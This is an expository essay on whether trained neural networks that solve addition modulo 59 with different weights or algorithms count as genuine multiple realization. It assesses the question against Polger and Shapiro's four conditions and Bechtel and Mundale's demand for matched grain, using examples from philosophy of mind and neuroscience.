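# When Different Trained Networks Realize the Same Algorithm: Genuine and Trivial Multiple Realization

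## Multiple realization and the ways trained networks differ

Multiple realization occurs when lower-level things of relevantly different kinds have the same higher-level property or carry out the same higher-level process. Philosophers of mind introduced the idea to argue about minds and brains. Their usual example is pain, which humans and octopuses can presumably both feel although their nervous systems have little in common. Artificial neural networks raise the same issue but are easier to inspect, because researchers can train many networks on one task and read every number inside them.

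Addition modulo 59 is a convenient task for this. The count returns to 0 after 58, so 58 + 3 gives 2, and there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a random 80 per cent of these pairs, tested them on the rest, and kept only the runs that got every held-out pair right, as most did. Two networks that passed this test both add correctly, but their internal numbers differ. Do they add in two different ways, or in one way with irrelevant differences in detail?

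The realized kind is what the two networks are supposed to share, whether that is addition modulo 59 or a particular procedure for it. The realizers are the networks, or the parts of them that carry out the computation.

### The thesis in the philosophy of mind

The mind–brain identity theorists of the 1950s held that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H2O. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in "Psychological Predicates" (1967), later republished as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He argued that an identity theorist would have to find one physical-chemical state such that any organism is in pain exactly when its brain is in that state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to be capable of this state, and creatures that cannot feel pain would have to be incapable of it. As a matter of natural law, any extraterrestrial that can feel pain would also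 have to be capable of it.

Putnam granted that pain might have a single physical correlate across species. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure even though they evolved from different kinds of cells, and evolution may have converged in the same way on a correlate of pain. But identity theorists made their claim about every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. Putnam's candidate was hunger. If "hungry" applies to both a mammal and an octopus, but its physical correlate differs between them, the theory is false. An identity theorist could still call "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. He had no neurological data, so his argument depends on his judgement that it is "overwhelmingly probable" that a predicate of this sort exists.

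Putnam's own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state. Functional states can be described by a table that lists, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of every next state and every motor output. The table defines the internal states only by their relations to one another and to the inputs and outputs, so two organisms with quite different brains can satisfy the same table. Putnam added that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organization and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical detail. With trained networks, even the first inference is shaky, because two networks can match in behaviour but compute the answer in different ways.

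Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that sciences such as economics can state generalizations that physics cannot. Suppose economics or psychology has a law that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. Reducing it to physics in the classical sense requires bridge laws that match S1 and S2 with physical kinds P1 and P2, and a physical law that leads from P1 to P2. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills, or signing a cheque. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and he saw no chance that physics has a law about the things on that list.

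He expected psychology to stand to neurology in the same way. Different neurological structures might serve the same psychological function, in different organisms or in one organism at different times, and an automaton with no neurons might have the same psychology. Psychology would then remain a separate science even if neuroscience were complete, because neurology does not group things into the kinds that psychological laws describe. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a core motive for such arguments was to keep cognitive psychology independent, and on the strongest versions cognitive scientists neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance.

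Some critics accept that mental kinds have many realizers but deny that this blocks reduction. Their usual example is temperature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry discusses. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and a different quantity in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Its reduction is nevertheless a textbook success, carried out separately for each domain. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) identified a reductionist thesis that follows from one of the argument's own premises.

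Other critics doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed. In one well-known experiment, neuroscientists redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent, which seems to give sight a second realizer. The Open Encyclopedia article reports two objections from sceptics: the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. To be a case of multiple realization, the example needed a more similar capacity in more different tissue. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "relevantly" means in the definition of multiple realization, and the same is true for networks.

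### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are correct. Zhong and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 passes through its training examples.

The network that Zhong and colleagues call Model A takes a pair of numbers and looks up an embedding for each, a list of 128 weights that represents the number. Attention then moves information between positions in the input. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the inputs determine how much each position contributes. Zhong and colleagues fixed these proportions in Model A, so its attention step amounts to adding the two embeddings and multiplying the sum by some weights.

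The result then goes to a layer of 512 units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (Without some such bend in the calculation, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single one.) A last set of weights produces 59 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest logit gives the network's answer. In symbols, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two embeddings, each including a term for its position:

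$$y = x_2 + V(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$z = y + b_{\text{out}} + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_{\text{in}} + W_{\text{in}}\,y)$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,z$$

Here $V$ contains the weights of the attention step, and each $W$ and $b$ is another block of weights. The first two lines begin with $x_2$ and $y$ because each step adds its result to its input. The first line begins with $x_2$ alone, without $x_1$, because the network gives its answer at the second position.

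Trained variants are networks trained on the same task that differ in seed, width or architecture. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its initial weights. Changing only the seed gives a network with the same equations but different weights.

Width is the number of units in a layer. Zhong and colleagues varied the length of the embeddings from 32 to 512 and kept the ReLU layer four times as wide. The embedding table grows from 59 × 32 = 1,888 weights to 59 × 512 = 30,208, so nobody can compare a narrow network with a wide one weight by weight.

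Changing the architecture changes the equations themselves. Model B uses standard attention instead of Model A's fixed proportions, so it can multiply quantities from the two inputs, while Model A has only addition and the ReLU. As one might expect, Zhong and colleagues found that the two networks add by different methods.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

"Method" needs a more exact definition, and most writers on the subject take one from David Marr's work on vision. Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, and explained them with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the register computes and why. It computes sums, because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and so on) together define addition. The middle level is how the register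 represents numbers and what algorithm it uses on them, for instance Arabic numerals added from the right with a carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. Even with a fixed representation, several algorithms can often carry out the same process, and the same algorithm can run in very different materials. A child who adds column by column may be following the same algorithm that a cash register carries out with wires and transistors.

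For a network that adds modulo 59, the function is the table that pairs each of the 3,481 inputs with its answer. The algorithm is the sequence of steps from input to answer, together with how the network represents numbers during those steps. Zhong and colleagues describe two such algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. The implementation is the weights and units that carry out the steps. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's scheme to artificial networks, also place units, layers and attention heads at the implementation level.

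The fit is not perfect, because weights are not hardware. The same weights can run on different chips. An earlier version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr 1976), handles this better. It has four levels, including one for an algorithm committed to particular mechanisms and another for those mechanisms in hardware. Weights belong naturally on the first of these two levels and chips on the second. Moving a network to a new chip changes only the hardware, whereas trained variants already differ in their weights.

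Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on what counts as their output. Two networks can assign the highest logit to the same answer and differ in all their other logits. In Model A, the logit of the correct answer depends clearly on the difference between the two inputs, a pattern Zhong and colleagues did not see in Model B. The two networks compute the same function if only final answers count as outputs, but if the logits count, they compute different functions and so have no shared function to realize in two ways.

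### Two questions about any pair of networks

We can ask whether several algorithms realize one function, or whether several sets of weights realize one algorithm. Philosophers have discussed both kinds of question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam came to hold that mental kinds are both "compositionally" plastic, meaning that systems of different physical make-up can share them, and "computationally" plastic, meaning that systems in different computational states can share them. He used the second claim against his own earlier theory that mental states are functional states.

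The two questions can have different answers for the same pair of networks. If one network runs the Clock and another the Pizza, the pair is a candidate for two realizations of addition modulo 59, but it is no evidence that the Clock has more than one realization, since only one of the networks runs it. Two Clock networks with different seeds use the same algorithm for addition, and whether they count as two realizations of the Clock depends on whether their weights differ in a way that matters.

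They also need different evidence. Marr observed that algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, which allows psychologists to tell them apart by their behaviour. A network that answers all 3,481 pairs correctly has no failures to study, so identifying its algorithm requires examining its logits or its internals. For the question about weights, differences are easy to find, because a new seed practically guarantees one. It is harder to decide which differences are relevant. If every difference in weights counted, each training run would yield a new realization of whatever algorithm it learned, and multiple realization would be trivially common.

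Philosophers have proposed two tests that bear on this. Polger and Shapiro set four conditions for genuine multiple realization, and Bechtel and Mundale require matched grain, meaning that the realized kind and its realizers must be described equally finely. They devised these tests for minds and brains, and no published study appears to have applied either to trained variants. Zhong and colleagues write of different algorithms and make no claim about multiple realization. A verdict on whether their networks show multiple realization is therefore an application of the philosophers' tests and should not be presented as an experimental finding.

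The answer matters for explaining how a network works. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many algorithms may solve the same task, so a network's success does not reveal which one it uses. Researchers who examine a network's internals to find out would like their results to hold for other networks too, and He and colleagues list the universality of features and circuits across models among the field's main assumptions. But an explanation that cites an algorithm applies to a trained variant only if the variant runs that algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock in a network much like Model B before Zhong and colleagues began their study. Someone who assumed that Model A also ran the Clock would have predicted its answers correctly but its logits incorrectly.

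## Polger and Shapiro's four conditions for genuine multiple realization

Two corkscrews can differ in colour, in metal, or in the mechanism that draws the cork. In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argued that only a difference in mechanism makes them two realizations of a corkscrew. On his view, realizers have to differ in causally relevant properties, meaning properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity in question. Steel and aluminium are both suitable for drawing corks, so a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are identical for this purpose.

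The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a difficulty Shapiro saw for anyone who hopes to find many genuine cases as a dilemma. Two things that share many causally relevant properties are not distinct realizations, but if they share few, hardly any laws will be true of both, and there is little reason to put them under one kind. All mousetraps can catch mice, and camera eyes and compound eyes both let an animal see, but Shapiro called generalizations like these "numbingly dull". Rosenberg (2001) replied that the source of multiple realization in nature also produces causally relevant differences. Even so, a genuine case needs two things that are alike enough to form a useful kind but differ in how they do what makes them members of it.

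### The wording of the conditions

Shapiro and Thomas Polger tried to say exactly when this happens in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Their "Official Recipe" concerns things of two types, A and B, and two ways of classifying them, S1 and S2. As and Bs are multiple realizers of a kind when they meet four conditions:

- (i) As and Bs belong to the same kind in a model or taxonomic system S1.
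- (ii) As and Bs belong to different kinds in a model or taxonomic system S2.
- (iii) The factors that lead to their different classification in S2 must be among those that lead to their common classification in S1.
- (iv) The relevant S2 variation between As and Bs must be distinct from the intra-kind variation between them in S1.

Endicott explains in *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization* that S1 is a classification by function and S2 is a more basic one. A shop might list all its corkscrews together (S1), while someone who repairs them sorts them by mechanism (S2). Conditions (i) and (ii) therefore can't be applied to corkscrews in general, but only to two named types of corkscrew and a classification that separates them. In a review of Polger and Shapiro's book, Baysan quotes their remark that the question of multiple realization is "always specific and contrastive".

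Condition (iii) excludes irrelevant differences by requiring that whatever separates As from Bs in S2 also help to make them members of the kind they share in S1. Condition (iv) excludes differences that are relevant but are only the ordinary variation found among members of any kind, or "intra-kind variation". In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro give the example of two crows whose wings have different numbers of feathers. That difference does not justify concluding that the crows realize the kind "wing" in two ways.

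### Corkscrews and watches

Polger and Shapiro define a corkscrew as a device that removes a cork with a screw that twists into it and a mechanism that pushes cork and bottle in opposite directions, as Levin (2016) reports in her review of their book. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever, and a double-lever corkscrew has two. Both are corkscrews, so they meet condition (i), and they differ in mechanism, so they meet condition (ii). They meet condition (iii) because the levers supply the force that draws the cork, so the feature that differs is part of what makes each device a corkscrew. They meet condition (iv) because the difference between one lever and two is distinct from the small differences among waiter's corkscrews or among double-lever ones.

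Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fail condition (iii), because colour doesn't affect how they draw corks. If the handles instead differ slightly in length, the pair meets condition (iii), because length affects how a corkscrew works, but fails condition (iv), because small differences in length are variation between individual corkscrews of the same kind.

In her review of the book, Marion Godman finds the example of watches more helpful. A mechanical watch gets its energy from winding, and an escapement controls its movement. A quartz watch gets its energy from a battery, and an oscillating crystal controls its movement. A watchmaker can sort watches by these features, which also enable each watch to tell the time, so mechanical and quartz watches meet the conditions. A watch that runs slow and one that runs fast fail condition (iv), because their rates matter for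 telling the time but also vary among watches with the same mechanism. An hourglass fails condition (i). In the APA Blog's *On Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro say it is not sufficiently "watch-like" to be a realization of a watch.

A corkscrew's metal is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than its colour. A corkscrew has to be rigid, and its metal makes it rigid, which suggests that the metal is relevant. Levin reports that Polger and Shapiro exclude it because corkscrews of either design can be steel or aluminium. Endicott reports a more general test from the book, which is whether the two things need different mechanistic explanations. A steel watch and a titanium watch that work in the same way don't need different explanations.

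Condition (iv) is the least clear of the four, and commentators explain it differently. Endicott takes it to exclude differences within a single physical kind, such as smaller and larger wings that fly on the same principles. But condition (ii) already requires different kinds in S2, so on this reading condition (iv) adds little. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a 2012 version, in which Shapiro and Polger required the S2 variation to be "greater than" the individual differences in S1. On the encyclopedia's account, the difference between the realizers must do more than map onto individual differences in the realized kind. A slow watch and a fast one fail this test because their workings differ only in ways that correspond to their difference in timekeeping. This reading makes condition (iv) independent of condition (ii) and better fits Polger and Shapiro's arguments about real cases.

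### Ferrets, opsins and memory

Polger and Shapiro accept at least one case of multiple realization from nature, since the camera eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects meet all four conditions. Mammals and octopuses both have camera eyes that work by the same mechanisms, so their eyes are not two different realizations of a camera eye. Polger and Shapiro argue that most of the well-known psychological examples are not multiple realization either.

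One of these is the rewired ferrets. Those that had learned one response to sounds and another to lights gave the response for lights, which suggests that they saw with auditory cortex. Normal visual cortex has columns of cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, and a two-dimensional map of the retina. Normal auditory cortex has no such columns, and its map of the cochlea is one-dimensional. The rewired auditory cortex developed columns like those of visual cortex, although their characteristic pinwheel patterns were much sparser. The rewired ferrets' sight was poorer in tests with faint or closely spaced stripes.

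Polger and Shapiro argue that the rewired ferrets see less well than normal ferrets and so do not have the same visual capacity, which means the case fails condition (i). They also argue from the anatomy that the rewired cortex resembles visual cortex to the extent that it processes vision, and does the job less well to the extent that it differs. The difference between the two brains then explains only a difference in how well the animals see, like the difference between a slow watch and a fast one.

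The argument from performance is the weaker of the two. Godman objects that people differ in working memory, yet psychologists still study it as one capacity. Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, adds that a short-sighted ferret sees less well than a healthy one without having a different kind of vision. Fang also disputes the argument from anatomy. Cells in the rewired cortex clump together more than in normal auditory cortex and less than in visual cortex, so Fang classes the rewired cortex as a third kind. A third kind would satisfy condition (ii), but condition (iv) requires the difference to do more than make sight worse. Fang answers that the unusual parts of the rewired cortex may help to produce sight, since they are connected to the rest, but cites no experiment that isolates their contribution.

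Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett proposed human colour vision as another case. The retina's cone cells contain light-sensitive proteins called opsins. Two versions of the red opsin differ in one amino acid, serine or alanine at position 180, and are most sensitive to slightly different wavelengths. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, in which people identify numerals on coloured plates, and so count as having normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that normal colour vision has more than one realization. Polger and Shapiro reply that the case fails condition (iv), because the opsin differences are not distinct from individual differences among people with normal colour vision.

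In *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, Aizawa (2022) accepts that a more sensitive colour-matching test detects differences between people with different opsins, but argues that these people still share the property the Ishihara test screens for. He also objects to how Polger and Shapiro apply condition (ii), because vision scientists sort opsins, but not people, by peak sensitivity.

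Aizawa's better example is transducin, a protein that passes on the signal after an opsin has absorbed light. Because transducin acts after the opsin has responded to a particular wavelength, Aizawa argues, differences in it do not change which colours a person can tell apart. If so, Polger and Shapiro could not object, as they do with the opsins, that these differences cause individual differences in colour vision. However, Aizawa is inferring from known mutations that people's transducin is likely to differ in the relevant properties. Someone who accepts the four conditions could also ask whether physiologists regard two versions of transducin as different kinds of mechanism.

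Sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, though their nervous systems differ enormously. Polger and Shapiro respond with kind-splitting, which means concluding from a difference in realizers that a supposedly shared kind is actually several kinds. They hold that "memory" covers several related psychological processes, each found in only some of these animals. The physical differences then correspond to psychological differences, so the case fails condition (i).

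Splitting a kind is a sound defence of the identity theory only where there is independent evidence of a difference in the higher-level kind. Without that requirement, anyone could remove any case of multiple realization by splitting the kind. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim had earlier suggested that pain might be divided into human pain, octopus pain and Martian pain, each with its own physical basis. Polger and Shapiro defend splitting memory on the grounds that scientists have found psychological differences among at least some of the processes called memory, and Levin considers this a good defence in principle. Aizawa and Gillett reply that scientists sometimes keep a kind despite its different realizers, and that the history of memory research fits the argument less neatly than Polger and Shapiro suggest.

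Memory can also look more uniform at another level of description. The philosopher John Bickle pointed out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Aizawa replied that the proteins in this chain have different amino acid sequences in different species. Bickle classifies the same molecules more coarsely than Aizawa does, and Bechtel and Mundale's demand for matched grain addresses this problem.

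### Why the conditions are so strict

Polger and Shapiro defend their conditions by giving multiple realization a "job description", which is to count against the identity theory. The similarities and differences that amount to multiple realization must therefore be at least an apparent obstacle to identifying mental kinds with brain kinds. An identity theorist can allow that two brains in pain differ in many small ways, just as two glasses of water can differ in temperature and both be H2O. Polger and Shapiro remark that tiny differences in potassium atoms could hardly make psychology independent of neuroscience.

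Aizawa challenged them on this in the online discussion of *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*. His example was the reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves. The reflex keeps working as a child's head grows, so something in the nervous system must adjust. He thought this a more promising case than the ferrets, because natural selection would favour a reflex that stays constant during growth, whereas ferrets did not evolve to recover from rewired nerves. Polger and Shapiro replied that they doubted anyone had thought such variation blocks reduction. Variation that does not block reduction is not multiple realization in their sense. They allowed that the disagreement might be partly verbal.

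Strict conditions on multiple realization are still useful for trained networks because explanatory generality matters there, even though no identity theory is at stake. Nobody claims that addition modulo 59 is identical to a particular set of weights. But Polger and Shapiro give multiple realization a broader role than refuting identity theories. In another reply to Aizawa, they write that their account would be in trouble if multiple realization had nothing to do with reduction, "explanatory generality or relevance", or the choice between theories.

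Polger and Shapiro's argument can be extended to trained variants on this basis, although they do not make this extension themselves. A difference between two variants is significant if it prevents an explanation of one from applying to the other. Differences that play no part in the calculation cannot do this, which supports condition (iii). Small differences of degree usually cannot either, because the same explanation covers both networks once a number in it is changed, and this supports condition (iv).

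The support is weaker than in the philosophy of mind, however, because it depends on what someone wants to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a complaint by Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) about biological robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its lower-level mechanisms change. Condition (iv) would probably exclude many such cases, so she suggests the conditions may miss something interesting about living systems. Someone who studies how networks cope with damage could make the same complaint. The strict conditions suit the question of whether an explanation of one network also applies to another, but other questions may need a looser standard.

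### Objections to the conditions

Aizawa noticed that Polger and Shapiro are inconsistent about whether their conditions are sufficient or necessary. In their online summary, two types are multiple realizers *if* they meet the four conditions, which makes the conditions sufficient. In the book, they call the conditions jointly necessary, and they rely on this whenever they reject a case for failing one. Shapiro replied that he meant the conditions to be jointly sufficient and would also call each one necessary, though Polger might not go so far. They then both accepted the two claims, but added that they might be convinced to add more conditions. For a pair of networks, failing a condition is therefore a clearer result than meeting all four, because a new condition could overturn only the latter.

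Aizawa and Gillett have a more permissive account, on which a property is multiply realized if something has it because of one set of properties, usually properties of its parts, and that thing or another has it because of a different set at the same scientific level. In their simplest example, hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have no dipole moment, meaning that their electric charge is evenly distributed. This is because each molecule consists of two identical atoms, which attract electrons equally. But hydrogen atoms attract electrons less strongly than oxygen atoms do, so the two kinds of molecule lack a dipole moment because of different properties of their atoms.

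Polger and Shapiro object that this account lets any variation count, even a difference of a single molecule. Aizawa denies this, citing Gillett's example of two aluminium corkscrews, one of which contains a trace element that turns it slightly yellow. The element contributes nothing to drawing corks, so the corkscrews are not two different realizations. Aizawa and Gillett therefore require relevance, much as condition (iii) does, but they have no requirement like condition (iv), and they count the properties of steel and aluminium as different realizations. Multiple realization becomes extremely common on their account, but Aizawa sees no harm in that, because sexual reproduction is also common and biologists do not think it trivial.

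He is right that common things can be important. For trained networks, though, the permissive account would count nearly every new random seed as producing a new realization. That might correctly describe how networks are composed, but it would not help a researcher decide whether an explanation of one network applies to another. Condition (iv) helps by excluding some of the differences that Aizawa and Gillett would count.

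Fang accepts the four conditions but disputes the claim that few natural cases meet them. For Fang, a realizer is a set of parts organized in a certain way, so two realizers can differ in their parts, their organization, or both. One example is two enzymes, pyruvate formate lyase and biosynthetic thiolase, which Fang says carry out the same chemical transformation. The lyase uses radical chemistry, which involves molecules with unpaired electrons, and the thiolase uses ordinary acid–base chemistry. Although the enzymes share some important parts, Fang argues that the conditions require only a relevant difference between realizers.

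Fang's other example is the Antarctic icefish, which has no haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood of most vertebrates. Oxygen dissolves directly in its blood, which holds less than a tenth as much as the blood of related red-blooded fish. The icefish makes up for this with two to four times the usual volume of blood and a heart that pumps far more blood per beat. This is a stronger example than the ferrets because these differences compensate for the missing haemoglobin, and the animal breathes well enough to thrive. A sceptic could reply that icefish also need less oxygen, so their respiration does a slightly different job. Even if both examples succeed, they concern enzymes and fish, so they count against Polger and Shapiro's remark that multiple realization is much less common in nature than people think, but not against their claims about minds.

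Levin has the opposite worry, that Polger and Shapiro count realizers as the same too easily. They treat the structural resemblance between the rewired and normal ferret cortex as enough to make them one kind of realizer, and she asks whether that resemblance is physical or only functional. The difficulty is greater with machines. Polger and Shapiro say that it begs the question to assume that a machine with a psychology like ours would differ relevantly from a brain. Endicott infers that a brain of neurons and a "brain" of computer chips would not be two realizations if both worked by the same mechanistic principles. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard is so liberal that such cases might better be described as multiple realization. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro respond to her review by discussing the scope of their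 argument, but they don't address this objection.

Her worry is partly about who decides which similarities are relevant. Polger and Shapiro leave that to the sciences that study the realizers. Mark Couch (2018), whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, points out that scientists in one field often disagree about how to classify things. He also finds two ideas of relevance in the book. In one place a difference is relevant if the science of the realizers treats it as a different way of producing the effect, and elsewhere if it helps to explain the function. A difference could meet the second standard but not the first, since it might help to explain the function before any scientist had a name for it.

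### S1, S2 and intra-kind variation in trained networks

Couch's point applies more strongly to trained networks, because researchers have no settled classification of the mechanisms inside them, so any choice of S1 and S2 is a proposal. Researchers also have to make that choice before they judge a pair of networks, since someone who has already seen the networks could choose an S2 that makes them alike or different as desired. The table gives one proposal for each of the two questions about a pair of networks.

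| Question | S1 puts together | S2 separates | Intra-kind variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do several algorithms realize one function? | Networks with the same input-output function | Networks that run different algorithms | Differences in outputs too small to change the function |
| Do several sets of weights realize one algorithm? | Networks that run the same algorithm | Networks whose units and weights carry out its steps by different mechanisms | Differences in how closely the networks follow the algorithm |

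For the question about weights, S2 has to group some networks with different weights together, as a watchmaker groups all quartz watches. If S2 classified networks by their exact weights, every network would be its own kind, and any two networks would meet condition (ii) automatically. S2 could instead sort networks by the operations their parts perform, for example by whether a part multiplies two quantities or only adds them.

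Researchers can test condition (iii) by changing a weight. If they can change it freely without affecting the steps or output that the two networks are supposed to share, a difference in that weight is irrelevant, like the colour of a handle. If changing it interferes with those steps, the weight is relevant, although the networks may still differ only in degree.

To apply condition (iv), researchers can train many networks that differ only in seed and measure how much the shared function or algorithm varies among them. The condition excludes a difference in weights that only makes a network's logits slightly larger, just as it excludes the difference between a slow watch and a fast one. It does not exclude differences in weights that have no effect on the outputs, because these do not map onto any variation in the function. Whether they count as genuine multiple realization depends on conditions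 (ii) and (iii).

Kind-splitting is possible here as well. If the logits count as outputs, Model A and Model B fail condition (i). By the standard that Polger and Shapiro apply to memory, counting the logits as outputs would need a reason beyond a difference in the algorithms.

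## Bechtel and Mundale's demand for matched grain

The grain of a description is how finely it divides things into kinds. Bickle and Aizawa disagreed about the molecules of memory because Aizawa used a finer grain. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1997) argued that multiple realization looks common because philosophers describe minds at a coarse grain and brains at a fine one. They expanded the argument in a 1999 article with the same main title.

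### How neuroscientists divide the brain

Putnam wrote about physical-chemical states of the brain. Bechtel and Mundale call this notion of a brain state "something of a philosopher's fiction", because neuroscientists usually study activity in a particular part of the brain. To do so, they must decide where one part ends and the next begins.

Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map, which neuroscientists still use, divides the human cortex into 47 areas. He drew borders where the cell types or the thickness of the layers changed, but his ultimate aim was a theory of what the areas do. He examined 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave areas in different species the same number if he thought they corresponded. Felleman and van Essen later distinguished 32 areas in the visual cortex of the macaque alone. Patterns of connection helped them identify nearly all of these areas, while differences in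 cell structure helped with only a minority. About half of the areas contain an orderly map of the visual field. Bechtel and Mundale point out that connections and visual field maps both matter for function, since connections carry information between areas and the maps preserve the layout of the scene.

Neuroscientists also apply what they learn from one brain to others. Paul Broca had a patient who could say only "tan" after damage to his left frontal lobe, and anyone who draws a general conclusion about speech from this case assumes that the same area does the same job in other people. Brain-imaging researchers fit many people's brains to a common template and average the signals. Bechtel and Mundale argue that the results would disappear in the averaging unless people's brains had much in common. Neuroscientists who studied monkeys with brain damage proposed that one visual pathway identifies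 objects and another locates them, and researchers then used this proposal to explain human vision.

Neuroscientists group brain areas partly by function and often across species. They ignore many detailed differences between a macaque's brain and a human's when they decide whether two areas are the same.

### Hunger in humans and octopuses

In Putnam's example of hunger, the grain changes partway through the comparison. We can say that a human and an octopus are in the same mental state only if we ignore which foods they want, how they look for them and under what conditions. If we then compare their brains neuron by neuron, we will find enormous differences. Hunger seems to have two realizations, but only because we described the brains in more detail than we described hunger.

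| Description of hunger | Description of the brain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: a state that makes an animal seek food | Fine: the particular cells and connections active in each species | One mental state with two kinds of brain activity |
| Coarse: a state that makes an animal seek food | Coarse: activity in the parts of the brain that control food-seeking | One mental state with one kind of brain activity |
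| Fine: a state that makes an animal seek certain foods in a certain way | Fine: the particular cells and connections active in each species | Two mental states, each with its own kind of brain activity |

Only the first row looks like multiple realization. Bechtel and Mundale accept either of the other two, because both use the same grain for mind and brain. They add that when different brain activity seems to make no mental difference, this is usually because nobody has described the mental states finely enough. They conclude that multiple realization looks far less plausible once the grain is constant, but they do not claim to have proved that it never happens.

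They also argue that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect. We can treat a human's hunger and an octopus's as the same state if we want to predict whether a hungry animal will look for food, but not if we want to predict what it will eat. In their view, philosophers called both states "hunger" without specifying a purpose for which this made sense.

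### Evidence from related animals

Much of the evidence from brain mapping comes from closely related animals. Biologists call a trait homologous in two species if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and homoplasious if it evolved separately in each. Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objected that only homoplasious traits can count as evidence for or against multiple realization. Similarly, if two watches from one factory have the same mechanism, we learn little about whether there are other ways to build a watch.

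Mark Couch's *A Defense of Bechtel and Mundale* (2004) appeared in the same journal. One possible defence is that their claim concerns animals that actually exist. If most animals with minds have inherited the same brain areas, multiple realization is rare among them, even if minds could be built in other ways. But this defence works better for humans and macaques than for humans and octopuses. Brodmann compared only mammals, so his map cannot show that the octopus brain has a counterpart to whatever underlies human hunger.

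Kim's distinction is also useful for trained networks. Networks trained from different seeds inherit no weights from each other, so if they learn the same algorithm, they have converged on it, at least partly because the task and architecture favour it. If someone copies a trained network and trains the two copies further, a shared algorithm may just be left over from the original.

In the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, Aizawa doubts that evidence about where a function occurs can settle how many realizations it has. Even if damage to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, always causes the same loss of vision, different people's V1 cells might be organized in different ways to do the same work. Likewise, a tailpipe is always at the end of a car's exhaust system, but tailpipes have many different structures.

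Pete Mandik replied in the comments that neuroscientists identify V1 partly by how its cells are organized, not just by its location. This helps Bechtel and Mundale if that organization is specific enough to exclude different ways of doing the same work. Another commenter defended them by saying that they were describing a working assumption of neuroscientists and allowed for exceptions. Aizawa's most serious worry was circularity. If neuroscientists define an area as whatever part of the brain performs a function, they discover nothing by finding that the function always occurs in that area.

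Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that some neuroscientists explicitly reject the assumption that each function has one location. Price and Friston compared brain scans of healthy people with scans of patients who had damage in the areas healthy people use for tasks such as naming pictures. The patients performed the tasks normally, but with activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy people were necessary for the tasks. They explain such results by degeneracy, the biological term for structurally different parts performing the same function. Figdor also points out that researchers treat a homology between species as a hypothesis. Some researchers studying macaque vision expect the accepted similarities with human areas to decrease as they learn more.

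### Is neuroscience irrelevant if minds are multiply realized?

Bechtel and Mundale also wanted to show that psychologists can learn from neuroscience. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reconstruct their central argument as follows:

1. If mental states are multiply realized, neuroscience is irrelevant to psychology.
2. Neuroscience is relevant to psychology.
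3. Therefore, mental states are not multiply realized.

McGrath and Russin accept the second step but reject the first. People can play chess with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach, or on a computer, so chess is multiply realized. Someone who didn't know the rules could still learn something about them from the pieces on an ordinary board. The pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Similarly, a brain can provide evidence about how a mind works even if other things could realize the same mind. Figdor made much the same objection in 2010.

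I think this objection succeeds against the three-step argument but doesn't affect the argument about grain. Whether or not psychologists can learn from neuroscience, it is a mistake to describe hunger coarsely and brains finely, then treat the mismatch as a discovery.

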